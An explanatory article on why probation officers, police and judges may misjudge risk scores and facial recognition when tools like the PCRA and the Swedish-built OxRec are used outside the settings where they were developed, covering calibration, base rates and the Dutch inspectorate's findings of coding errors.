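# Why professionals trust automated risk scores on assumptions that do not hold where they work

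## What does it mean to trust a risk score, and when is that trust justified?

A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded facts about a case, that estimates how likely a stated outcome is within a stated period. Probation officers use such scores to judge who is likely to reoffend, police officers to judge who is likely to suffer another attack, and child-protection workers to judge which child is likely to come to harm. In each of these jobs, the score is advice, and the person using it makes the final decision. *An Overview of the Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment* (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2018) reports that American criminal justice agencies began scoring people under supervision as early as 1923, and cites research in which statistical tools combined with professional judgement generally did better than judgement alone. This research gives an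 officer a reason to think well of risk scores in general, but it does not establish how far she should trust a particular score in her own office.

When a federal probation officer in the United States takes on a man leaving prison, she has 30 to 60 days to write a case plan that sets how closely she will supervise him. She interviews him, reads his file and fills in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), the federal probation system's own risk score. Officers use the PCRA to decide whom to target for intervention, as the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Post Conviction Risk Assessment* page explains, and people in the lower categories get fewer contacts. If the result is "low/moderate" and she accepts it, she will see him rarely and spend the hours on somebody else. She cannot check the prediction first, because the months it covers have not happened yet.

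### How a score is made

The category on her screen is based on other people's records. To build the PCRA, researchers at the Administrative Office studied 51,428 people who had started federal supervision on or after 1 October 2005. They collected the system's records of these people's criminal history, schooling, work, drug and alcohol use, social ties and attitudes, then searched law-enforcement records for any new arrest after supervision began. They used statistical analysis to select the items that best predicted an arrest, and tested the resulting tool on another 51,643 people.

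Turning such items into a probability takes a set of weights. A common method is logistic regression, which has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

In this formula, p is the probability of the outcome, each x is a recorded fact, such as the number of earlier arrests, and each b is the weight that best fits the past cases. The constant a sets the overall level of p, so it depends on how common the outcome was in those cases. Many tools round the weights to whole points that an officer can add up.

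The designers then choose cut-offs that divide the range into categories, of which the PCRA has four. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (2018) reports a later study of 113,281 people whom officers had assessed during ordinary supervision. Within 12 months, 4% of people in the low category had a new arrest, compared with 12% in low/moderate, 23% in moderate and 35% in high. So about two in three "high-risk" people were not arrested that year. An officer who takes "high" to mean "will probably be arrested" has misread the label, however good the tool is. Moving a cut-off would also change the category of some people near it, although nothing about them had changed.

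These percentages are also rates for groups. The developers of an earlier federal score warned that it could not determine whether a person with a score of 4 would be among the 40% who reoffend or the 60% who do not.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the weights. The PCRA, an American score, counts new arrests. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use the Offender Group Reconviction Score, which predicts *proven* reoffending within one or two years, according to the Prison Reform Trust's submission to the *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry*. An arrest that never leads to a conviction counts under the PCRA but not under the British score, and an unreported crime counts under neither. The two scores predict different outcomes, even though both could easily be described as "the risk of reoffending".

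### Two things that "accurate" can mean

A trainer who tells the officer that the PCRA is accurate may mean that it ranks people well. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. At 0.75, the person who was arrested again has the higher score in three out of four such pairs. The PCRA's AUC ranged from 0.709 to 0.783 when its developers first tested it, and from 0.70 to 0.77 in the later study of officers' own assessments.

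He may instead mean that the percentages are right, so that among people scored at 30%, about 30% have the outcome. This is called score calibration, and the AUC does not measure it. If the probabilities in a list were correct, doubling them all (from 10% to 20%, from 15% to 30%) would make every one wrong but leave the AUC unchanged, because everyone would stay in the same order.

In a study of 14,310 people under federal supervision, which the Administrative Office summarises, the PCRA strongly predicted arrest for both men and women but overestimated the likelihood for women. The AUC was 0.70 or higher in every age group, yet the scores were too high for people aged 41 and over and too low for those aged 25 and under. But among 34,794 Black and white people, those with the same score had essentially the same probability of a new arrest regardless of race.

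Whether the percentages need to be accurate depends on the decision. An officer who has time for ten intensive cases and is choosing them from a list of women of similar age needs only the ranking to be right. She also needs accurate percentages if she is comparing a woman with a man or following a rule that starts extra visits at a fixed probability.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the vocabulary for describing an officer's trust in a risk score comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The probation officer is in such a situation because she does not know what the man will do, and if he hurts someone, she will have to explain why she was not visiting him.

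Reliance is what an officer does with the score, whether she follows it, adjusts for it or sets it aside. Lee and See described a sequence in which beliefs about a tool shape trust, which is an attitude, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own judgement also affect this process, so trust guides reliance without fixing it. An officer with too many cases may follow a score she doubts, and another may depart from a score she trusts because a rule requires her to. In a study of 58,524 people under federal supervision, officers changed the PCRA category in almost 10% of cases. Two-thirds of those overrides followed agency policy, mostly a policy about sex offenders, so counting overrides would be a poor way to measure distrust.

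Researchers often use reliance as a measure of trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that studies count how many times people follow a system's predictions to measure both well-matched trust and appropriate reliance, although the two are distinct ideas. According to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), experiments have found that the complexity and uncertainty of a task change how much people rely on an AI system but not how much they trust it.

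Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the tool. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) ties it to a particular task and user, so the same software can deserve trust for one job and not for another. The PCRA, for example, is meant to improve supervision after conviction, and the Administrative Office states that it has not fully examined the use of risk tools for other purposes, such as sentencing. A judge who relied on the score at sentencing because probation officers trust it would be using it for a task that the evidence on supervision does not cover.

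### Matching trust to the tool

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. *Use* is choosing to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much. *Disuse* is neglecting a tool that would have helped, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. These often arise because designers ignore how rare the condition is when they set the alarm's sensitivity. *Abuse* is when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for how this affects the people who work with it. The last term is useful because an officer's misuse or disuse may begin with someone else's decision.

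According to Lee and See, trusting a tool more than its capabilities warrant can lead to misuse, and trusting it less than they warrant can lead to disuse. They call a good fit between trust and capability "calibration", but statisticians use the same word for a property of the score, so "well-matched trust" is a clearer term.

Trust can match a tool's capability on average and still be wrong in a particular case. An officer could be right about how well the PCRA works overall and still misjudge how far to trust its score for the 50-year-old woman across the desk. The part of their account that matters most for risk scores is therefore how finely trust follows differences in capability. When trust has poor *resolution*, a large change in what the tool can do produces only a small change in trust. For example, the AUC drops from 0.75 to 0.60 and the officer feels only slightly less sure. *Specificity*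 is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the tool as a whole. An outside team found that the PCRA predicted common offences, such as drug and property crime, well and rarer ones, such as immigration offences, less well. An officer whose trust has high functional specificity would rely on it less for the rarer offences. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it also shifts when circumstances change in a way that affects the tool.

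Lee and See found that people base trust in automation on three kinds of information: how it has performed, how it works, and what its designers meant it for. People reason from one to another, so an officer who sees that a tool has performed well may conclude that its method is sound, and from there that it suits her purpose. Lee and See noted that trust based on several of these kinds of information is more stable than trust based on one. That stability is presumably a drawback if all the information comes from the place where the tool was built, because people may keep trusting the tool after a move that should have made them doubt it.

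### Out-of-context assumptions

An out-of-context assumption is a belief about a tool that was true or plausible where people built, tested or first used the tool, but is false where the officer uses it. The phrase is a working description, not an established term. The closest idea in the older literature is Lee and See's remark that misuse occurs when people "inadvertently violate critical assumptions" and so rely on automation inappropriately.

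An invented example shows how a careful officer can still misread a risk score. A developer tests a score in a large city, finds that 30 of every 100 people scored at 30% have a new arrest within a year, and reports this honestly. A rural county buys the tool, and an officer there plans her time using the report. Police in her county make fewer arrests for the minor offences that account for many of the city's arrests, so only 15 of every 100 people scored at 30% there have a new arrest within a year. The officer expects 12 of her 40 clients with that score to be arrested, but the correct expectation is 6. The score may still rank clients correctly in her county. If so, she is right to see these clients before those scored at 10%, but wrong about how many hours they need.

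*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) sets out a distinction from philosophy between *justified* trust, which rests on good evidence, and *well-grounded* trust, which fits what the trusted party can really do. Trust can be either one without the other. In the paper's example, forged performance reports give a reader good reason to trust too much. The officer's report was genuine, and everything in it was true of the city. Her trust was justified by what she had been told, but it was badly grounded in the county where she acted on it. Reading the evidence more carefully would not help her much, because she lacks evidence from her own county.

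Steinmetz and colleagues rate tools on a four-level scale, and a tool whose performance is known only on a *similar* task gets the second level. The third requires systematic testing on the actual task, and the fourth also requires measuring how well people do their own work with the tool. The federal probation system has also had reason to doubt that a score's past performance would carry over. In 1991 a committee of judges asked for a new score because they were concerned that the ones in use were losing predictive accuracy. The Administrative Office later considered buying a commercial tool but built the PCRA instead. One reason it gave was that the other tools had been developed on data from outside the federal system.

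A false assumption can also produce too little trust. The Administrative Office acknowledged that the first version of the PCRA did not properly assess a person's propensity for violence, and officers frequently overrode it for people with persistently violent histories. Version 2.0, which came into use in early 2017, added a violence assessment. An officer who learned on the old version and still raises the risk level by hand in every such case, because "the tool ignores violence", is acting on a belief that used to be correct. It is harder to say how much more trust the new version deserved at first. Its AUC for violent arrests was high, at 0.79 to 0.82, but the developers had drawn their violence indicators from a sample of 1,642 cases, and in 2018 the Administrative Office had not yet validated the addition on assessments that officers had completed on the job.

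Research on how people respond to risk-scoring tools has a context problem too, because the experiments seldom include the police, probation and child-protection officers who use them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 used lay participants or online crowd workers. These participants have no caseload and will not have to explain later why they closed a file. But the professionals are hard to recruit. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) studied a predictive-policing tool in the Netherlands in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*. Serving officers were hesitant to take part amid the debate over the EU's AI Act, so the researchers worked with 12 retired officers and 180 crowd workers instead.

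## Which assumptions fail when a score is used in a new setting?

When an agency adopts a score developed elsewhere, it usually keeps the original items, weights and cut-offs. An officer who relies on the developers' results assumes six things: that the people her office assesses are like the developers' cases, that the score predicts the outcome she cares about, that her colleagues record facts as fully as the people who recorded the developers' data, that "high risk" means the same probability in her office, that conditions have not changed since the developers collected their data, and that people with the same expertise work with the tool. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the software works as intended.

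Some of the most concrete accounts of such failures come from people who build these tools. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector Decision-Making* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) reports interviews from late 2016 with 27 people who worked on predictive models for public agencies in five OECD countries outside the United States. The interviewer took notes instead of recording. The researchers did not seek a representative sample, so the interviews show how a tool can go wrong but not how often. They are also dated and describe early systems.

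### People who differ from the developers' cases

Each weight in a score reflects how strongly a factor was associated with the outcome in the cases used to develop the score. Suppose that in a city with plenty of jobs, most unemployed people on probation also drink heavily or have lost touch with their families. A score developed there would give unemployment several points because it predicts arrest well. In a county whose main employer has just closed, many people without these problems are unemployed too. The score would add the same points for them, although unemployment predicts arrest much less well there.

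In *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court required written warnings in any presentence report that included a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 3* reproduces these warnings. One was that COMPAS compared defendants with a national sample, and that nobody had yet completed a cross-validation study for a Wisconsin population. The scores may still have been accurate in Wisconsin, but judges there had no local study showing that they were.

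A score can also be inaccurate for an office inside the system that built it. The PCRA overestimates risk for older people and underestimates it for younger ones. These errors can cancel out nationally, but in a district where most people on the caseload are over 41, the overestimates outweigh the underestimates, so officers there would expect more arrests than occur.

### An outcome that is not the one the officer fears

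Developers can fit a score only to recorded outcomes. Much offending is never recorded, so they use arrest or conviction instead, and an officer who relies on the score has to assume that these closely track offending.

A score based on arrest records can rank people wrongly when police catch a larger share of offenders in some places than in others. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 40% of the people on probation commit a new offence within a year. Police arrest half of these people in the neighbourhood they patrol heavily, but only a quarter in the other, so the records show rates of 20% and 10%. If any item in the score differs between the neighbourhoods, the score will tend to rank people from the heavily patrolled one as riskier, and a test against arrest records will appear to confirm the ranking. If police had caught the same fraction in both, the recorded rates would still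 have understated offending, but the ranking would have been sound.

A justice ministry used conviction as a stand-in for offending. One of its modellers told Veale and colleagues that a model trained on convictions might pick out races whose members were simply more likely to be convicted. The team left race out, although a senior academic had asked why it was ignoring something so predictive. Leaving race out does not fix the problem with using convictions to measure offending, because other inputs, such as the number of earlier convictions, can carry the same distortion.

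Some scores combine different outcomes, and Partnership on AI objects to American pretrial tools that give a single number for the risk that a defendant will either miss a court date or be arrested again. A parent who lacks childcare is more likely to miss court, but that problem has much less to do with crime, and she may only need practical help. A judge who takes her high score as a sign of danger may detain her instead. The *Loomis* warnings covered a related mismatch, the use of COMPAS in sentencing when its developers had intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

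The period a score covers matters as much as the event it predicts. A police officer leaving a house after a domestic dispute wants to know the risk for that night, but a two-year score gives the risk for the whole two years. If a 30% risk were spread evenly over that period, the risk on any one night would be about 1 in 2,000. Real risk is uneven, and may be many times higher on the night of a violent row. A score based on facts like age and past convictions does not reflect that increase, because the row did not change those facts.

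### Gaps and habits in the records

Many scores count an event as not having happened if it is missing from the record. If a man's earlier arrests took place in another state and his file does not show them, he gets the same points as a man with no arrests. Scores can also be too high, since an office that keeps fuller records than the developers had will produce higher scores for the same people.

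A modeller in a regional police force gave Veale and colleagues an example of how recording habits become predictions. The force wanted to know when it would need the most staff for missing-person reports. A woman in its area phoned whenever her child was out after 10 p.m., and the matter would be settled about half an hour later. Her calls made the data look as if children always went missing at 10 p.m., so the modeller had to remove her calls by hand.

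In the other example, the force had very few reports of human trafficking. After a tip-off, someone in its intelligence unit looked into cases at car washes, which the force had hardly investigated before. The next model predicted trafficking at car washes and nowhere else. The modeller said the force had "produced models that tell us where car washes are". Trafficking does happen at car washes, so officers who followed the predictions might well have found more of it and gained confidence in the model, without learning anything about the places nobody had investigated.

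The modeller noticed in both cases. Veale and colleagues point out that this was partly luck, because agencies collect data for operational reasons, often in a different department from the one that builds the model. A patrol officer may not know that a model uses her entries, and the modeller may not hear that she has started to record things differently.

### What "high risk" means at a different base rate

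The same police modeller had worked with neighbouring forces on a model to predict where road collisions would happen. Very few of its 40 million records involved a crash, so the model appeared to be 100% accurate, which impressed senior managers. A program that predicted "no crash" every time would also have been almost 100% accurate, but useless. The model's precision, the share of flagged cases in which a crash occurs, was only 20%, though that may still be a good result for an event this rare. The modeller found that managers understood this figure best as a one-in-five chance of an accident at a flagged spot tomorrow.

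Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. If b is the base rate, s the share of true cases that the tool flags, and c the share of other cases that it clears, then:

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

The following figures are for 1,000 cases scored by a tool that flags 70% of the people who will have the outcome and clears 70% of those who will not.

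| Base rate | People who will have the outcome | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 280 | 180 | 61% |
| 20% | 200 | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| 10% | 100 | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| 2% | 20 | 14 | 294 | 5% |

An officer who learned to use the tool in an office with a 40% base rate has seen most of the people it flagged go on to have the outcome. If she transfers to an office with a 10% base rate, about four in five of the people it flags will not. The tool still distinguishes between the two groups as well as before, but there are fewer true cases to find and more people who can be flagged by mistake. She should, however, trust the tool more when it clears someone. At the 40% base rate, 120 of the 540 people it cleared went on to have the outcome, or 22%. At 10%, the figure is 30 out of 660, or just under 5%.

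When a score gives a percentage, an analyst can correct it for the new base rate. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

A base rate of 40% has odds of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, and a base rate of 10% has odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. When the base rate falls from 40% to 10%, its odds are divided by 6, so the correction divides each person's odds by 6 too. A score of 50% has odds of 1, which become 1/6, a probability of about 14%. Likewise, 80% becomes 40%, and 20% becomes about 4%. Everyone stays in the same order. In the logistic regression formula, the correction lowers the constant a by about 1.8 and leaves the weights unchanged.

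The rule comes from Bayes' theorem, which calculates a person's odds of an outcome by multiplying the base-rate odds by the strength of the evidence about that person. The strength of the evidence is how many times more common a record like theirs is among people who have the outcome than among people who do not. The correction changes the base rate but not the strength of the evidence, so it is valid only if the original percentages were right and nothing except the base rate differs between the two settings.

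That condition is easy to break. In a hypothetical city caseload, three-quarters of people have a 50% risk and the rest have a 10% risk, so the base rate is 40%. A rural office supervises the same two groups, but only a quarter of its caseload has the 50% risk, so its base rate is 20%. If the score already distinguishes the two groups, its 50% estimate for the higher-risk group is still correct in the rural office. An analyst who applied the formula to the lower base rate would reduce that estimate to 27%, and officers would then see these people too rarely.

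In a county whose police make fewer arrests for minor offences, the risk of arrest falls most for people whose records point to minor offending, so no single multiplier would correct the predicted risk for everyone. A low local arrest rate is therefore a reason to check how often local people with each score were arrested, but it doesn't justify a correction by itself.

### A world that has moved on

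A score can become outdated even in the office where it was first used. The justice ministry's modeller told Veale and colleagues that the system changed slowly, but that new sentencing rules could bring "influxes of different sorts of people" into prison. A score fitted to earlier prisoners would then be applied to a different population. The meaning of old records can also change. Many American states have decriminalised marijuana possession, and Partnership on AI suggests that past convictions for it should arguably count differently when predicting future crime. The *Loomis* court required a warning that staff must keep monitoring risk tools and re-norming them as populations change.

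Sometimes using a tool changes the patterns it was built to predict. A police lead in a large city told Veale and colleagues about a trial of a system that predicted where crime would occur. In the first four weeks, the lead said, the probability of being correct "just tanked". Officers had gone to the predicted places, and crime had moved or spread out. It was unclear whether police had dealt with the easiest cases first or offenders had adapted. The team decided to update the model every two to three weeks and add data on where officers had been and what they had done. By the third update, the predictions were improving. A probation service could not update its model this way so often, because it has to wait a year or more to find out whether a prediction was right.

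Supervision can gradually distort a score. Suppose officers make weekly visits to 100 people who were each given a 40% chance of arrest, and the visits prevent 10 of the 40 expected arrests. The records will show 30 arrests, and developers who refit the score to those records will give similar people a 30% chance. That figure is correct only for people who get weekly visits. If officers stop visiting because the score is lower, the expected number of arrests will return to 40.

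### The people around the tool

In one national project that Veale and colleagues describe, local intelligence officers checked maps of predicted crime before anyone acted on them. The officers read the local news and crime reports, and they might know, for example, that the council had just changed all the locks in a building the map still showed as a burglary risk. They also presented their view at a weekly meeting with patrol officers and managers. Any success such a project has is due to both the maps and the intelligence officers.

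Another district can easily copy the software, but not the skill of the intelligence officers who work with it. A developer on a different predictive-policing project said that new precincts had to invest in a process for turning predictions into patrols. Some set one up, but the person who checked the maps before they reached the planner might be "not quite qualified enough". An officer in such a precinct could expect too much of the tool even after reading an accurate report of its results elsewhere.

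Selling models across borders raises the same problem on a larger scale. The head of analytics at one European tax agency was concerned that a large supplier was selling another, poorer European country models trained in other jurisdictions, and expected them to fit that country's problems badly. The buyer also seemed unprepared to pay for staff who could understand or alter the models, which would make a bad fit hard to correct. The informant does not compete with the supplier, but this is one second-hand opinion with no measurements behind it.

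### Facial recognition in the laboratory and on the street

Researchers have tested facial recognition both on good photographs and in the street, so it shows unusually clearly how much a change in test conditions can matter. The software compares a face with a stored set of faces and gives each pair a similarity score. This score is used to identify a person, whereas a risk score estimates what that person may do later. According to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from NIST, the US standards institute that tests such software, a similarity score is not a probability either. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1 and others use 300 to 10,000, and the threshold for declaring a match depends on the product and often on its version.

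The leading facial recognition products rarely miss anyone when the photographs are good. Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* reports that, in NIST's September 2026 results, an algorithm from Panasonic missed 0.2% of people when it compared mugshots with mugshots and 1.9% when it compared photographs from border crossings. The median miss rate across algorithms also rose with the number of people on file, from 0.61% with 640,000 to 10.34% with 12 million. NIST set the threshold for each test so that 0.3% of searches for people who were not on file produced a false match.

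Police often have worse pictures than these. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment that gradually degraded computer-generated faces, found that the software missed more true matches as image quality fell. False matches were much rarer, but low contrast or too much brightness could produce many of them, and they can be disastrous for the person identified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the case of Christopher Gatlin, whom American police arrested without corroborating evidence after a search on a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit.

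The best comparison comes from Essex in England, where police scan passing crowds for people on a watchlist using software made by the company Corsight. When Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software, it identified 89% of the people it should have, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. In the first half of 2025, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford, and the system identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist, Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports. Street conditions may not explain the whole gap, because the force later sought an update to the software and the two teams may have tested different versions.

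False alarms did not get worse in the same way. The laboratory found one for every 5,700 faces with a watchlist of 18,000, and in Chelmsford they were extremely rare. After the force resumed its scans in April 2026, it reported none among 353,000 faces, according to Corsight figures relayed in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the laboratory's rate there would have been about 62, although a shorter watchlist would lower that number. An Essex officer thus has fair reason to take an alert seriously, but much less reason to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that no wanted person has walked by.

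Essex Police also assumed that a threshold tested on one company's software would work on another's. The force said it would use a threshold of "0.6 or above" so that false alarms would fall equally on different demographic groups. That number came from the laboratory's earlier test of NEC's software, which the police in London and South Wales use. No such evidence supported using it on Corsight's scale.

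Expertise also varies among police who use facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026) covers an official inspection of how British forces search stored images, along with a Home Office survey of 779 users. Roughly a third of officers wrongly thought that a match counts as legal evidence of identification, or were unsure. Inspectors also found that investigators did not always corroborate a possible match before acting on it. NIST's figures for an algorithm do not measure whether users understand a match's legal status or corroborate it.

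### The portability trap, and scores that do transfer

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe a *portability trap*, in which people take a technical solution from one social context and reuse it in another without understanding that it may mislead or do harm there. They trace this mistake to the training of programmers, who learn to admire code that works anywhere. Machine learning encourages the habit because it groups problems by their mathematical form. Predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend, whether a borrower will default and whether an applicant will be a bad employee are all "classification", so the same method appears to suit all three.

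Their argument implies that a designer who studies one court closely, models how its staff behave and chooses assumptions that hold there has made a tool for that court. The better it fits that court, the less reason there is to expect it to fit another. Selbst and colleagues add that even two courts doing the same kind of work may differ so much in what fairness requires that a system would not transfer well between them.

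They also doubt that statistical adjustment can solve the problem. Methods for adapting a model to a new setting, such as the very simple base-rate correction, treat context as a change in how often facts and outcomes occur together. But two courts could have identical defendants, records and arrest rates and still respond differently to a high score, and comparing their data sets would not reveal this. If one sends a reminder before the hearing and the other sends the defendant to jail, a wrong flag does far more harm in the second court, so a sensible cut-off there would be different.

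This is a conceptual argument, mainly about fairness. It gives good reason to expect problems when a tool is used in a new setting, but it does not show that predictions always get worse, and some hold up well. The PCRA's developers built it from existing records. When officers then completed it themselves for new clients, under ordinary work pressure, it ranked people about as well as it had in the first tests. The staff and time period were different, but this was still within one probation system. OxRec, a score built on Swedish prisoners, still ranked people moderately well in the Netherlands, although its percentages needed correcting.

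A score's ranking of people should often hold up better in a new setting than its percentages do, because the ranking gets worse only when the relation between the facts it uses and the outcome changes more for some people than for others. A good ranking result from elsewhere is therefore safer to rely on than percentages from elsewhere.

Local validation, which compares a score's predictions with what happened to local people, can expose several false assumptions at once. If the caseload is unusual, the files contain little information or the base rate is lower, the predictions usually won't match the outcomes. But validation has to use the outcomes that local staff recorded, so if police arrest some groups more readily than others, a score that reproduces this pattern will pass the test.

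## What happened when Dutch probation officers used a score tuned on Swedish prisoners?

The Dutch probation service had OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, validated on Dutch cases before officers began using it in 2018, but the software still gave them wrong percentages for about seven years. The fullest account is *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), which the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published on 12 February 2026. Inspectors read the source code, validation studies and training material, and interviewed staff. Some of the faults they found came from applying a Swedish score to Dutch cases. Others were coding mistakes that would have produced wrong results in Sweden too, so they did not result from using the tool outside its original setting.

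### What OxRec predicts and who sees the result

OxRec estimates the probability that a person will reoffend within one year and within two, with separate figures for any new offence and for a violent one. The Dutch version uses 13 facts: sex, age, time in detention, whether the current offence was violent, any earlier violent conviction, marital status, education, work, income, a score for the person's neighbourhood, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and psychological problems. For any new offence, a risk below 30% counts as low, 30% to 50% as medium and anything higher as high. For a violent offence, the limits are 10% and 30%, so a 35% risk counts as high rather than medium.

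Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted people, for example on whether treatment or a ban from a certain area would reduce the risk of reoffending. An officer first looks into the person's housing, finances, relationships and other circumstances. She must then fill in OxRec. The software shows her the result, immediately prompts her for her own final judgement, and copies OxRec's percentage and category into the report. She may depart from the score if she gives reasons. Officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and the inspectorate found its estimates in 97 published court rulings.

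### Swedish weights, Dutch cases

Researchers at the University of Oxford built OxRec from the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They used Cox regression. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, an article on whether EU law on AI covers OxRec, trace this method to the 1970s, when the statistician David Cox developed it to calculate patients' chances of survival. A Cox model adds up the weights for a person's characteristics and turns the total into a probability:

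p = 1 − S^exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

S is the probability that someone whose x values are all zero does not reoffend during the period. Each weight raises or lowers the rate at which people reoffend. For violent reoffending, drug misuse has a weight of 0.4117, which multiplies the rate by about 1.5. Being a woman has a weight of −1.364, which divides the rate by almost 4.

These weights come from data on Swedish prisoners, but Dutch officers also use them for suspects and for convicted people who are not in detention. The Dutch definitions differ from the Swedish ones for 11 of the 13 inputs. For example, the Swedish researchers counted people as working if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also count volunteers and people who look after their children. A father at home with a toddler therefore gets the Swedish weight for paid work, which may not be accurate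 for him.

OxRec's developers validated it for the Dutch probation service on 15,401 people from 2011 and 2012. It ranked people less well than in Sweden, with an AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.75. The Dutch result is still clearly better than guessing, but the inspectorate classes it as "limited" and the Swedish one as "reasonable". The developers thought the changed definitions and the differences between the two groups might have contributed to the drop. They had also left out two of the original inputs, so the move to another country may not account for all of it.

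OxRec's percentages greatly overestimated reoffending in the Dutch group, so the developers multiplied everyone's prediction by the same factor to make the average match the actual rate. The Dutch group reoffended less than the Swedish prisoners despite having more drug use and more violent offences. This suggests that the same recorded facts went with a lower risk in the Netherlands, but the correction is right for everyone only if the risk was lower by the same proportion for everyone. If drug use predicts reoffending less strongly there, for example, the reduced scores would still be too high for drug users and too low for other people, even though the average was correct.

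Refitting the weights to Dutch data would have dealt with this. The service could have had it done during the validation, or later with the records officers had collected since 2018, but it did neither.

### The two missing inputs

The Dutch service removed migration background from OxRec because the Dutch constitution forbids direct distinctions by ethnicity. Every client instead received 30.75% of the weight for having a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. The original formula would have given each person either the full weight or none.

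The Dutch validation data did not record severe mental illness, so the researchers calculated the scores as if nobody had it. Analysts often do this when they test a model on a whole group, but the probation service kept the same setting for individual clients. An officer who has just read a psychiatrist's account of a man's psychosis has nowhere to enter it, and OxRec's estimate for him is too low. Because the form does ask about psychological problems, she could easily assume that the score reflects his illness.

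The assumption that nobody has a psychosis is the clearest example in this case of an assumption used out of context. It was workable for researchers who had no data on psychosis, but it is plainly false when a probation officer has a psychiatrist's report diagnosing one.

There can be good reasons to leave an input out, as the inspectorate accepts. But the remaining weights then have to be estimated again, because each one depends on which other inputs are in the formula. If drug misuse is common among people with psychosis, for instance, a refitted formula would give drug misuse some of the weight that psychosis had. Deleting psychosis without refitting the formula loses that information.

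### Mistakes in the Dutch software

OxRec uses one formula for people who have been detained and another for people who have not. The Dutch software swapped them, which made the estimates too low for detained people and too high for everyone else.

The software also wrongly classed people who had spent less than six months in detention as not detained. Because the formulas were swapped, these people still got the correct formula, the one for detainees. Correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong one.

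Finally, the weight for drug misuse in general reoffending was 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. As a result, drug misuse multiplied the estimated rate of reoffending by about 1.67 instead of 1.77. In the standard Cox formula, a drug user whose risk should have been 40% would come out at about 38%. The mistake understated risk for a large group of clients, but it was much smaller than the errors that the swap could cause.

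All three mistakes had been in the software since 2018. The developers had tested the published formula before the service put its own version into use, so the AUC of 0.68 does not describe the scores officers saw. An officer who trusted OxRec because researchers had tested it on 15,401 Dutch people had a good reason to do so, but that test did not cover the version she was using.

Correct code would not have been enough either. The same officers use three other scores, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, and the inspectors found no coding errors in them. All three are based on mainly North American data. Only STATIC-99R has been validated on Dutch cases, which date from 1995 to 2002, and the validation did not test whether the percentages were right. Officers also see only a risk category for these scores, without a percentage. "High"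 starts at a 19.6% risk on STATIC-99R but at 50% for general reoffending on OxRec, so an officer used to OxRec could badly misjudge the risk.

### "About a quarter", 21% and 6%

To measure the effect of the faults, the inspectorate listed all roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of OxRec's inputs. For each combination, it calculated the risk twice, once with the correct formulas and all the original inputs, and once as the Dutch software did. Both calculations included the Dutch recalibration.

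| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with too low a percentage | 75% | 58% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Combinations with too low a category | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Combinations with too high a category | 6.7% | 1.7% |

Every percentage was wrong, even if only by a fraction of a point, but most stayed within the correct category. The category was wrong for about 21% of combinations for general reoffending and about 6% for violent reoffending. Violent reoffending had fewer category errors because its formulas for detained and non-detained people are more alike, so swapping them changed the results less.

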